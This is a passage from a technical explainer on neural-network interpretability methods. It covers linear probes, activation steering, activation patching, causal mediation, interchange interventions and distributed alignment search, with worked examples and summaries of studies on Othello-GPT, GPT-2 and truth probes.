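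In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) edited activations one layer at a time. Edits in the middle layers changed the predicted moves, especially early in the game. Linear probes read the board with 99.5 percent accuracy in the last two layers, but edits there had no apparent effect, probably because the model has finished using the board by then.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examines individual neurons, the units inside a feed-forward step, to find out how the model gets from the board to the moves. In one layer, short rules about the board accounted for most of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. Some neurons respond when a certain move is legal along a certain diagonal. The researchers turned off the neurons for one such pattern at a time. For squares away from the center,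 this cut the move's probability to under 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases where the move was legal through that pattern, compared with 0.8 percent where it was legal through a different one. This is evidence about the model's ordinary computation, which steering alone cannot provide. But the move usually kept much more of its probability, so other mechanisms must also contribute.

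### Splitting a truth probe into features

Language models have no rulebook that says how each edit should change the output, so researchers need other ways to tell which parts of a probe's direction matter. Tiwari and colleagues' study of a truth probe used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large set of directions while using only a few at a time:

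h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is on the current input. Most fᵢ are zero. The probe's reading likewise splits into terms fᵢ(w·dᵢ). A researcher can therefore subtract some features' contributions and leave the rest, which amounts to steering with a strength that varies with the input.

Tiwari and colleagues flipped up to 27 percent of answers by removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's output. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24 percent, compared with 5 percent for the shared features, so the features that affected the probe most had little effect on the answers.

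The gap was smaller in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. The flip rates were then 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 percent. The shared features also had an advantage, because they were selected partly for their influence on the answer. That advantage can't explain the whole result, since features chosen by influence alone flipped only 5.4 percent of answers. Deleting the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1 percent, so the direction as a whole did affect the answers.

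It is less clear that these features represent truth. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so more of those answers could change, but the rates also differ. About 12 percent of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4 percent of the "False" answers. This shift fits better with features that support the answer "True" directly than with Tiwari and colleagues' explanation, which is that the model lost evidence that the statements were true. They had instructed the model to answer falsely, and a model that followed this instruction by using its encoding of truth should become more likely to answer "True" when it loses that evidence.

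### Pushing the answer instead of the variable

A direction can support an answer directly because the model's final conversion from activation to scores is linear, apart from a rescaling step. Let u be the model's output weights for "True" minus its output weights for "False". Steering at the last layer then changes the output to approximately

Y' = Y + α(u·d)

If d points along u, pushing activations along d makes "True" more likely after every statement, whatever V is. The push would have the same effect in a model that didn't encode truth. A truth probe's direction can easily have a component along u, because a model that answers accurately usually outputs "True" when a statement is true.

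Bhalla and colleagues compared pushes along probe directions with equally large pushes along directions taken from the model's own output weights for a word. This second approach, called the logit lens, needs no examples of the topic. It generally succeeded more often, although every probe had classified its test examples perfectly. The researchers suggest that the probes learned spurious correlations in their training data, and that probes may also tend to detect words already in the text, while output weights concern the next word.

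Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds a similar pattern across variables. Steering worked best for variables that were readable through the model's output layer, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering towards a continent raised the target's probability by 0.77, while steering towards variables related to parity, which were almost unreadable through that layer, typically changed it by less than 0.01. This is useful for controlling a model, but it complicates using steering to explain one, because steering tends to succeed where it is easiest to push directly on the answer.

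A successful push therefore shows that the direction can change the output. The model ordinarily changes its output this way only if activations on normal inputs also differ enough along the direction. If activations for true and false statements differ by 2 units along d, but changing the answer takes a push of 20 units, the ordinary difference probably accounts for little of the model's behavior. Jayabahu's successful push in the secret-bit game was more than twice as long as a typical activation. Two activations of typical length can be at most twice that length apart, so the push was larger than any difference between them.

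Researchers can also change the question to check whether the intervention directly favors affirmative answers. If the model is asked whether a statement is false, a push towards truth should make "No" more likely, while a push towards affirmative answers should make "Yes" more likely.

### Medical errors that steering did not correct

A probe can also find a signal that steering fails to use. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer multiple-choice medical questions ten times each. Liu labelled a wrong attempt "overthinking" if the model got the same question right at least 60 percent of the time. A linear probe on the activation at the end of an attempt distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6 percent accuracy, a modest improvement on the 66.7 percent from always guessing the more common category. A probe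 that distinguished overthinking from correct attempts was 81.5 percent accurate.

Liu tried 29 steering configurations on up to 1,273 new questions, varying the direction, the strength, and the number and choice of layers, and none reliably helped. If these directions could be used to correct the model, pushing away from overthinking should have raised its score. Steering against the type of error that the probe detected changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.8 to +2.4. A single test could have missed a small benefit, but the results stayed close to zero across all the configurations.

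Liu's controls make some simple explanations unlikely. The same code steered the model's refusals, so the intervention itself worked. The pushes were also strong enough to affect the answers, because 38 to 56 percent of them changed in the runs Liu examined in detail, although random sampling would have changed some anyway. The changes did not favor the correct answers. Pushing along the direction shared by all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

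Several explanations remain. Liu measured only about 12 percent of the overthinking direction as specific to overthinking, and the rest overlapped with a general difference between correct and incorrect attempts. Pushing activations along it may therefore disturb computations that the model needs. Alternatively, the direction may be part of correct reasoning. Deleting it lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions made little difference, and Liu notes that both explanations fit this result. The signal may also come too late. Just before the model began its answer, a probe reached only 54.4 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so the later probe may be detecting the consequences of an error already made.

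The variable also does not match the task. A direction for overthinking indicates that an attempt is going wrong, but not which option is right, which differs from question to question. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar limit when they pushed three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers had varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had confidently repeated the same wrong answer. The push rarely produced a correct answer, even when the model had given one in another attempt.

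Liu's negative result applies to pushes that are the same for every input. A small nonlinear network that learned to edit each activation separately raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. So editing activations could correct at least some of these errors.

### Why a failed push is ambiguous

A push can fail even if the model uses V. The probe's direction may be wrong, as in the example where a later layer reads h1 + h2 and a push along that direction leaves the sum unchanged. The push may also reach only one of several copies of V, or a later layer may undo it, as happened to some of the edited Othello boards.

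A push can also fail to change the output because it comes after the model has computed its answer. Hazineh and colleagues trained single-layer Othello models and found that linear probes could read much of the board, but editing the board in the activations did not change the moves as it should have. Only the final linear conversion to scores comes after that layer, and it cannot work out legal moves from the board because legality depends on combinations of squares. The layer must have computed the moves alongside the board, so the experiment cannot show whether it used the board to do so. A push can come too late in a language model as well.

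If a push along the probe's direction does not change the output, researchers can run two checks to rule out some explanations other than the model not using V. They can apply a probe to later layers after the push, as Li and colleagues did, to see whether the new value of V persists. They can also steer a different variable at the same layer and strength to confirm that a push there can affect the output. If the new value persists and the comparison push changes the output, the null result is much stronger evidence that the model does not use V. However, the later probe may still detect a change that the model does not use.

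## Activation patching and what it adds

To steer a model, a researcher has to choose a direction and a strength, and a strong push can produce an activation that the model would never compute from a real input. In activation patching, the researcher instead copies an activation that the model computed on one input into a run on another input and checks whether the output changes.

### The procedure

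Suppose a researcher wants to find where a language model holds the information that determines which city it names. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe an experiment with three runs:

1. Run the model on a source input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run it on a base input, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output. The model predicts "Rome".
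3. Run the base input again, but replace one activation with the saved activation from the source run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The researcher repeats the third run for other layers and token positions to find where the replacement affects the output. In *PatchLens*, for example, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) copied the activation for "Tower" at layer 20 into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Large models have so many locations that researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching, an approximation that takes less compute. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) examines the errors this introduces.

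Most patches change the output only partly, so researchers calculate a normalized score:

patching score = (patched − base) / (source − base)

Each term is the output Y in one of the three runs. Here Y is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If Y is −5 in the base run, 4 in the source run and 1.3 in the patched run, the patching score is (1.3 + 5) / (4 + 5) = 0.7. The patch moved the output 70 percent of the way from its base value to its source value. A patching score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the output, and a negative score means it pushed the output away from the source value.

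### Restoring a behavior and breaking it

Either input can serve as the base. If the behavior being studied is the answer "Paris", copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that these two tests can give different results.

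Suppose the output depends on two components, A and B. Both equal 1 in the run that shows the behavior and 0 in the run that doesn't. Patching A alone then has these effects:

| Rule for the output | Restoring A where the behavior is absent | Breaking A where the behavior is present |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | No effect (1 AND 0 = 0) | Behavior lost (0 AND 1 = 0) |
| A OR B | Behavior restored (1 OR 0 = 1) | No effect (0 OR 1 = 1) |

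The OR rule describes a model with redundant copies of a variable. Deletion experiments can miss these copies, while a restoring patch can detect each one separately. But when the model needs several pieces of information at once, a restoring patch can miss all of them, and a breaking patch works better.

Some models also have backup components that become active only when the main one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70 percent of the loss, so a breaking patch there would reveal only about 30 percent of the main component's normal contribution.

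A sufficient activation may also be only the last step in a computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention step copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then detects the combination. Restoring the neuron's value brings back "Prize" even when the base input consists of random words, because the saved value already reflects the earlier attention step. Restoring only the attention step's output fails, because the base input still lacks "Peace".

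### Direct and indirect effects

Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which separates a cause's effects by the route they take. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The drug then has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this analysis to language models, with an internal activation in place of the aspirin.

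One of their inputs was "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" a probability of 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. For any activation in between, they distinguish three effects of this replacement:

- Total effect: change the word and let every activation respond.
- Direct effect: change the word, but hold the chosen activation at its value for "nurse".
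- Indirect effect: keep the word "nurse", but set the chosen activation to its value for "man".

Activation patching measures the indirect effect, with "nurse" as the base and "man" as the source. This effect is much easier to measure in a model than in a drug trial, because a researcher can run the same input through a model as many times as necessary, while nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared both with and without a drug.

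Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Suppose an activation M copies an input X, and X changes from 0 to 1. If Y = X AND M, the total effect is 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0, because changing only one of the two leaves Y at 0. If Y = X OR M, all three effects are 1. So a patching score of 0.7 does not mean the activation accounts for 70 percent of the output and other routes for the remaining 30 percent. In their experiments on gender bias, however, Vig and colleagues found that the two effects approximately added up to the total, which surprised them because the models are nonlinear.

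The indirect effect also combines every route from the activation to the output. Path patching separates these routes by sending the source activation to only one chosen later component, while all the others still receive the base activation. This can distinguish a component that affects the output directly from one that works through another component.

### How patching breaks the symmetry

A probing study cannot rule out the input as a common cause of the encoding and the output. In a patched run, the researcher keeps the base input fixed and changes only the activation. Everything that does not depend on that activation keeps its value from the base run, so any change in the output must have passed through the patched activation. Woodward's account of explanation requires this kind of intervention. In the earlier pair of small networks, copying h1 from an input with a different V would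 flip network A's output and leave network B's unchanged.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with arithmetic. A network adds three numbers, i, j and k, and its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output depends only on the second unit. A probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit, but patching that unit never changes the answer.

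They found the same kind of gap in a BERT model they had trained to judge how pairs of sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every baker eats no bread", relate logically. One intermediate step is to work out the relation between the two sentences' object phrases. Probes could read this relation at nearly every location they tested, even after they subtracted accuracy on a control task. But patching identified only a few locations where the relation affected the answer in the expected way.

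### What moves when a whole activation moves

Patching an entire activation can show where a cause is without showing which variable is responsible. The activation for "Tower" may contain the landmark's name, its city, its country, the language of the text and the answer the model is about to give. Copying it into the Colosseum run transfers everything that differs between the two activations. A patching score of 1 would show that something in the activation determines the answer, but not that the relevant part encodes the city.

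Some high patching scores are guaranteed. If a researcher replaces the activations at every token position of one layer with those from a source run, the later layers receive exactly what they received in that run, so the output has to match the source output whichever layer the researcher chose.

The choice of inputs limits what a patch can transfer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several alternatives to "The Colosseum is in":

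| Contrasting input | What mainly differs |
|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in" | The landmark and its location |
| "Il Colosseo è dentro" | The language |
| "The Colosseum is in the country of" instead of "the city of" | Which fact the model should recall |

Patching can detect only information that differs between the two inputs. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal where the model processes the person, but not what makes it answer with a country, because both prompts require one. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the contrasting prompt "essentially defines the task".

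Truth is hard to isolate with activation patching, because a true and a false statement also differ in wording, familiarity and the answer the model is likely to give. A successful patch between them could have transferred any of these.

### Pairs that name the variable

A better experiment uses a pair of inputs for which the hypotheses predict different outputs. Suppose a model adds three numbers, a + b + c, and a researcher suspects that it first computes the running total V = a + b. The base input is 2 + 3 + 4, so V = 5, and the source input is 1 + 1 + 7, so V = 2. The model outputs 9 for both.

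If the patch transfers only V, the model should add the source's running total to the base's last number and output 2 + 4 = 6. Neither input gives 6 on its own, so the patch can't have produced 6 by copying a finished answer. If the patched part carries the finished answer, the output stays 9.

An output of 9 would also result if the patched part had no effect at all. A source with a different answer, such as 1 + 1 + 8, separates these two possibilities:

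| What the patched part carries | Output with source 1 + 1 + 7 | Output with source 1 + 1 + 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 | 9 |
| Only a | 8 | 8 |
| Only b | 7 | 7 |
| Only c | 12 | 13 |
| The running total a + b | 6 | 6 |
| The finished answer | 9 | 10 |

The usual patching score can't be computed for the first source, because the source and base outputs are equal and the formula would divide by zero. The researcher instead checks whether the model outputs the exact number the hypothesis predicts.

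The output would also be 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 if the model kept a and b separate and the patch transferred both. To test for this, the researcher can look for a smaller part of the patch that transfers a alone and changes the output to 8. If no such part exists, the model has probably combined the two numbers.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues introduced an example like this to illustrate a general method. In their version, the base is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source is 4 + 5 + 6, so transferring the running total should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They call the operation an interchange intervention, which means setting part of a system to the value it would have had on a different input.

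A researcher can perform the same operation on an algorithm as on a network. The method therefore begins with a proposed algorithm, such as "add a and b, then add c". The researcher next matches each intermediate variable of the algorithm to a location L in the network, and then tests whether the same swap has the same effect in both:

network output on the base, with L taken from the source = algorithm output on the base, with V taken from the source

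If this equation holds for every variable and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's details but still correctly predicts the effects of intervening on its variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory further and treats mediation analysis, concept erasure and steering within the same framework.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange accuracy, also known as interchange intervention accuracy or IIA:

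interchange accuracy = pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap / all pairs tested

This figure depends on which pairs the researcher includes. If the algorithm predicts no change for half of the pairs, a location with no effect on the output scores 50 percent as long as the model answers correctly. Geiger and colleagues therefore focused on pairs for which the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the output.

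Interchange accuracy helps test whether V explains the output, not just whether the model uses an encoding of V. An ordinary patch shows that changing an activation changes the output. High interchange accuracy on well-chosen pairs also shows that the output changes as the meaning of V requires.

### Learning which part to swap

To transfer V without everything else in the activation, a researcher has to know which part of the activation encodes it. Transferring individual entries often doesn't isolate V, because a single entry can mix several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that computes p AND q. The network's weights rotate the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees, so each of its two internal units mixes p and q.

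Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Transferring p from the source to the base should change the answer from false to true, but copying the first unit leaves it false. If the researcher first rotates the two units back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates equal p and q. Copying the first coordinate from the source and then undoing the rotation changes the answer to true.

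Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the rotation. For a single direction r of length 1, the swap is

h' = h_base + (r·h_source − r·h_base) r

For example, let r = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (2, 1) and h_source = (3, 4). The base activation has a component of 2 along r and the source activation has a component of 5, so h' = (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4). h' matches the source along r and the base in the perpendicular direction. For a larger subspace, DAS swaps the components along several mutually perpendicular directions at once.

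To find the directions, DAS starts with random ones, performs swaps on many pairs of inputs, and compares each output with the algorithm's prediction. It then adjusts the directions to reduce the error while keeping the model's weights frozen. The researcher has to choose the size of the subspace, although an extension in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) and probing both use labels to learn directions. A probe's directions only have to predict V, while swapping activations along DAS's directions between inputs has to produce the right output. The success of DAS therefore depends on how the later layers respond to the swap.

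Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The network should answer "True" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. On the pairs used to train DAS, it reached 100 percent interchange accuracy, compared with at most 60 percent for a search through groups of individual neurons and about 50 percent for guessing. The researchers then tried to find a part of the subspace for "the first pair matches" that carried the identity of the first object. Accuracy was only about 51 percent, so the network seems to encode the relation itself.

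The same check gave a different result in a version of BERT that classifies whether one sentence implies another. The proposed variable was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". DAS again reached 100 percent, but a second search found parts of the subspace that carried the identity of an individual word with 97 to 98 percent accuracy. The subspace held the identities of the two words side by side rather than an encoding of their relation. This is the same ambiguity as between a + b and separate copies of a and b.

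Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the addition experiment on a real language model in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used DAS to test which quantities it encoded after each of its 12 layers.

Through layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could find and swap each number separately. At layer 11, only the complete sum passed the test. Between these layers, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sum of any other two, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and has no access to the third while processing the second. But even this sum predicted the effect of only some of the swaps. They conclude that the model represents different quantities for different inputs, so "the model computes a + b first" explains its answers on only some inputs.

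The complete sum had perfect interchange accuracy at every layer, including the early ones where the three numbers were still separate. The swapped subspace had 256 dimensions and covered every token position, so it could carry all three numbers at once. Later layers could then add them and produce the source input's answer. Perfect accuracy for the sum at a given layer therefore doesn't show that the model has already computed it there.

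High interchange accuracy can also mislead for two other reasons. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) argues that DAS may find a subspace the model doesn't ordinarily use. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that swaps often produce off-distribution activations.

### A model that counts objects

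In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared patching with probing at every layer of a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into a grid and treats each cell as a token. A separate summary token gathers information from the whole image, and the model uses it to produce its answer. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count black squares and rectangles, from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes.

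Their main example uses one image with objects A and B and another with only A. The model answers 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The researchers copied individual tokens between the two runs, one layer at a time. They also trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token.

| Layers | Patches that changed the answer | Probe on an object token | Probe on the summary token |
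|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Adding object B's token, or replacing it with an empty one | Low accuracy | Low accuracy |
| Middle | Replacing object A's token with its counterpart from the other image | Rising, but still inaccurate | Rises above 90% |
| Final | Replacing the summary token | Above 90% | Above 90% |

The early result is unsurprising, because copying B's token into the other run is almost like adding B to the image. The middle result is more surprising, because object A appears in both images and swapping its token doesn't add or remove an object. Copying A's token from the two-object image still changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. A's token must have contained information about the rest of the image, although a probe could not accurately predict the count from it.

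In the final layers, by contrast, a probe could read the count from object tokens with more than 90 percent accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. Similarly, in the late layers of Othello-GPT, a probe could read the board but edits had no apparent effect.

The results from the middle layers show that low probe accuracy is not good evidence that an activation is unimportant, but they don't show that the model uses an exact count there. In another test, Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's token from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle. In two of the middle layers, this raised the model's answer from 1 to 2, but the answer never reached 3. This suggests that the token carried partial information about the other objects. The probes were also given only one token at a time, so they would have missed a count spread across several tokens.

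The result for the summary token is harder to interpret. A probe could read the count from it by the middle layers, but patching it had no effect until the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention steps were still writing new information into the token. If so, the object tokens of the base image could have restored the base count after the patch. The null result would then show only that this copy of the count was not enough to determine the answer. Patching the summary token and the object tokens together would test this.

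Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, but they tested only one trained model and one very simple kind of picture.

### How the details change the result

Several choices in patching can change which parts of a model appear important. Zhang and Nanda studied some of these choices with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 small had identified three "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. A head is one of several units that work in parallel within an attention step.

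The results of patching depend heavily on which token the researcher changes in the input. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching missed most of the name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of patching found all three name movers. Changing those two names traces where the model processes the names themselves, while changing the second "John" traces the information about which name is the answer.

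The result also depends on how the researcher changes the token. Some researchers replace it with a similar one, such as another name, and others add random noise to its vector. In a separate test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect across layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

Noise can also disrupt the mechanism under study. On ordinary sentences, the name movers directed 58 percent of their attention to the correct name. After noise was added, they directed 26 percent to the correct name and 21 percent to the other. Replacing the token preserved their usual pattern, with the two names swapped. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise whenever possible.

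The choice of output measure can reverse a conclusion. In the factual recall experiment with noise, the researchers compared patches at the last token of the subject, such as the end of a landmark's name, with patches at the subject's middle tokens. Patches at the last token had 1.74 times the effect of patches at the middle tokens when the measure was the probability of the correct answer, but only 0.77 times the effect when it was the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect answers.

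Probabilities have two known problems as a measure of a patch's effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities also cannot fall below zero, so if the correct answer has a probability of only 3 percent in the base run, a patch that works against it can lower that probability by at most 3 percentage points.

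The difference between two scores avoids these problems, but a patch can increase it just by damaging the model's computation. In the Eiffel Tower example, the base run strongly favors "Rome", with Y = −5. A patch that destroyed the model's preference would raise Y to 0, giving a patching score of 5/9, or about 0.56, without supplying any information about the Eiffel Tower. The researcher should therefore check that the score for "Paris" has risen, not just that the score for "Rome" has fallen.

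The result of a patching experiment can depend heavily on the replacement value. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a language model to choose chess moves after a series of internal vectors that take the place of written reasoning. The model made legal moves 61 percent of the time. Setting the vectors to zero reduced this to 9 percent, but replacing them with one fixed vector, or adding random noise of matched size, made no significant difference, and removing them altogether did only mild damage. The drop to 9 percent probably came from the zeros themselves, which the model was not prepared to handle, so it is weak evidence that the model relied on the vectors' content.

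## When an intervention gives the right answer for the wrong reason

Unnatural activations can mislead by ruining a model's output, as the zeros did to the chess model's moves, or by producing exactly the output that a hypothesis predicts. In the second case the intervention seems to succeed, but the model produced the answer through a mechanism that it never uses on ordinary inputs.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

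Swapping an activation's component along some direction can change the output only if two conditions hold. The component must differ between the base and source runs, and changing it must be able to affect the output. An encoding of V that the model uses meets both conditions. Makelov and colleagues, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that a direction can also meet them by combining two parts that each meet only one:

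- A disconnected part varies with V, but nothing later in the network reads it.
- A dormant part would affect the output if it changed, but it stays the same on ordinary inputs.

Their example is a small network that copies its input x to its output. Its activation is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is Y = 2h2 + h3. The first entry is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and different swaps give these results:

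| What the researcher copies from the source | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The component along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the base and source differ by 4 in h1 and are equal in h2. A swap along (1, 1, 0) splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each entry. The change in h1 has no effect, but the change in h2 raises the output by 4. Judged by its output, this swap is as good as swapping h3. A linear probe could also recover x perfectly from the component along (1, 1, 0), so probing and patching would both identify the same wrong direction.

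The network does not use this direction as an encoding of x. Only the h1 part of the direction varies with x, and changing h1 alone does not affect the output. The swap worked because it also changed h2, which encodes nothing.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, on the task where the model must give the name that appears only once in a sentence. To do this, the model keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream and the name movers read it in later layers. The feed-forward step in layer 8 lies between those heads and the name movers but contributes little.

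That feed-forward step computes 3,072 numbers, which a linear map then reduces to the 768 that the step adds to the residual stream. The map must therefore discard at least 2,304 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for disconnected directions. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction among the 3,072 numbers and another in the residual stream. They then measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 percent means the preference is gone on average, and a larger reduction means it is reversed.

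| What the researchers swapped | In the feed-forward step | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(In the residual stream, they counted a direction as disconnected if the three main name movers do not read it.)

Intervening on the direction in the feed-forward step removed almost half of the model's preference, but most of that effect depended on including a part that no later layer can read. Swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the preference, although it should have transferred any real encoding too. The researchers found a direction with a larger effect even after replacing the step's weights with random numbers, so such a direction need not reflect anything the step has learned.

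They expect such directions to exist wherever a feed-forward step lies between a component that writes a variable to the residual stream and a later one that reads it. The step receives the variable as input, so some of its internal activations vary with the variable. Its output map can also write in nearly any direction, including the one the later component reads.

The same reasoning applies to methods that edit a fact by changing a layer's weights. Earlier work showed that these edits can succeed in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that an edit can work through a dormant direction, so its success does not show where the model stores the fact.

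The small network can also be described as computing x − x + x. The components along (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) both carry x, and their effects on the output are equal and opposite. On this description, the swap reveals one of two real signals that normally cancel. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic. Makelov and colleagues consider the cancelling signals less likely in a language model, because nearly every feed-forward step between two communicating components would need to contain a pair that cancels almost exactly.

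### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that this geometry is common but deny that it is an illusion. They argue that the test for it also classifies good directions as illusory. In the small network, the direction of h3 is (0, 0, 1). It splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. Swapping along the first part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so most of h3's effect appears to depend on the second, disconnected part.

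This result depends on the length of the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is only 0.45, whereas a swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. If we rescale the vector to length 1, the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 percent of its effect and h3 keeps only 20 percent. The test fails to identify the misleading direction either way because this network has a single output, so everything that affects the output lies along one line. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the output map produces 768 numbers.

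Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. Swapping along the feed-forward direction made the model choose the other name only 4.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent for the residual stream direction. They regard 4 percent as a failure to find anything, and note that their own studies routinely report much higher figures, such as about 85 percent. They also point out that the model's preference for the correct name can halve without changing its answer, as when that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

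Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a task, so a component that removes half of the model's preference matters, and three such components would together change its answer. That is a good reason to study small effects, but a researcher who judged the direction by interchange accuracy would not have mistaken it for the model's encoding of name position.

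In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues found directions that did change the answers, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to reproduce the source input's answer, which they consider an uninteresting hypothesis, and that it would probably fail on other facts. DAS should be fitted to many examples and tested on different ones.

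The two groups agree on where GPT-2 represents the position of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found this representation in the residual stream after layer 8, with about 70 percent interchange accuracy, and hardly at all in the feed-forward step. It is still unclear how often a well-run search would find a misleading direction without anyone noticing.

### Activations that the model never produces

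In the small network, the misleading swap produced the activation (3, 2, 1), although h2 is 0 on every real input. Grant and colleagues show that interventions commonly produce activations outside the natural distribution. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher copies the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that some swap of entries will leave the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In language models, they found that swaps with DAS, pushes along the difference between class averages, and reconstructions by sparse autoencoders all shifted activations away from the natural distribution.

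They call such a divergence harmless if it lies in directions that the later computation ignores, and pernicious if it activates a "hidden pathway" that is silent on natural inputs. One of their examples has three neurons that read a four-entry activation:

- neuron 1 = 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5
- neuron 2 = h2 − 0.5
- neuron 3 = h1 + h2 − h3 − h4

Each neuron outputs 0 if its total is negative. The network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than 0, and "B" otherwise. A researcher pushes the two B activations by (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the difference between the class averages:

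| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
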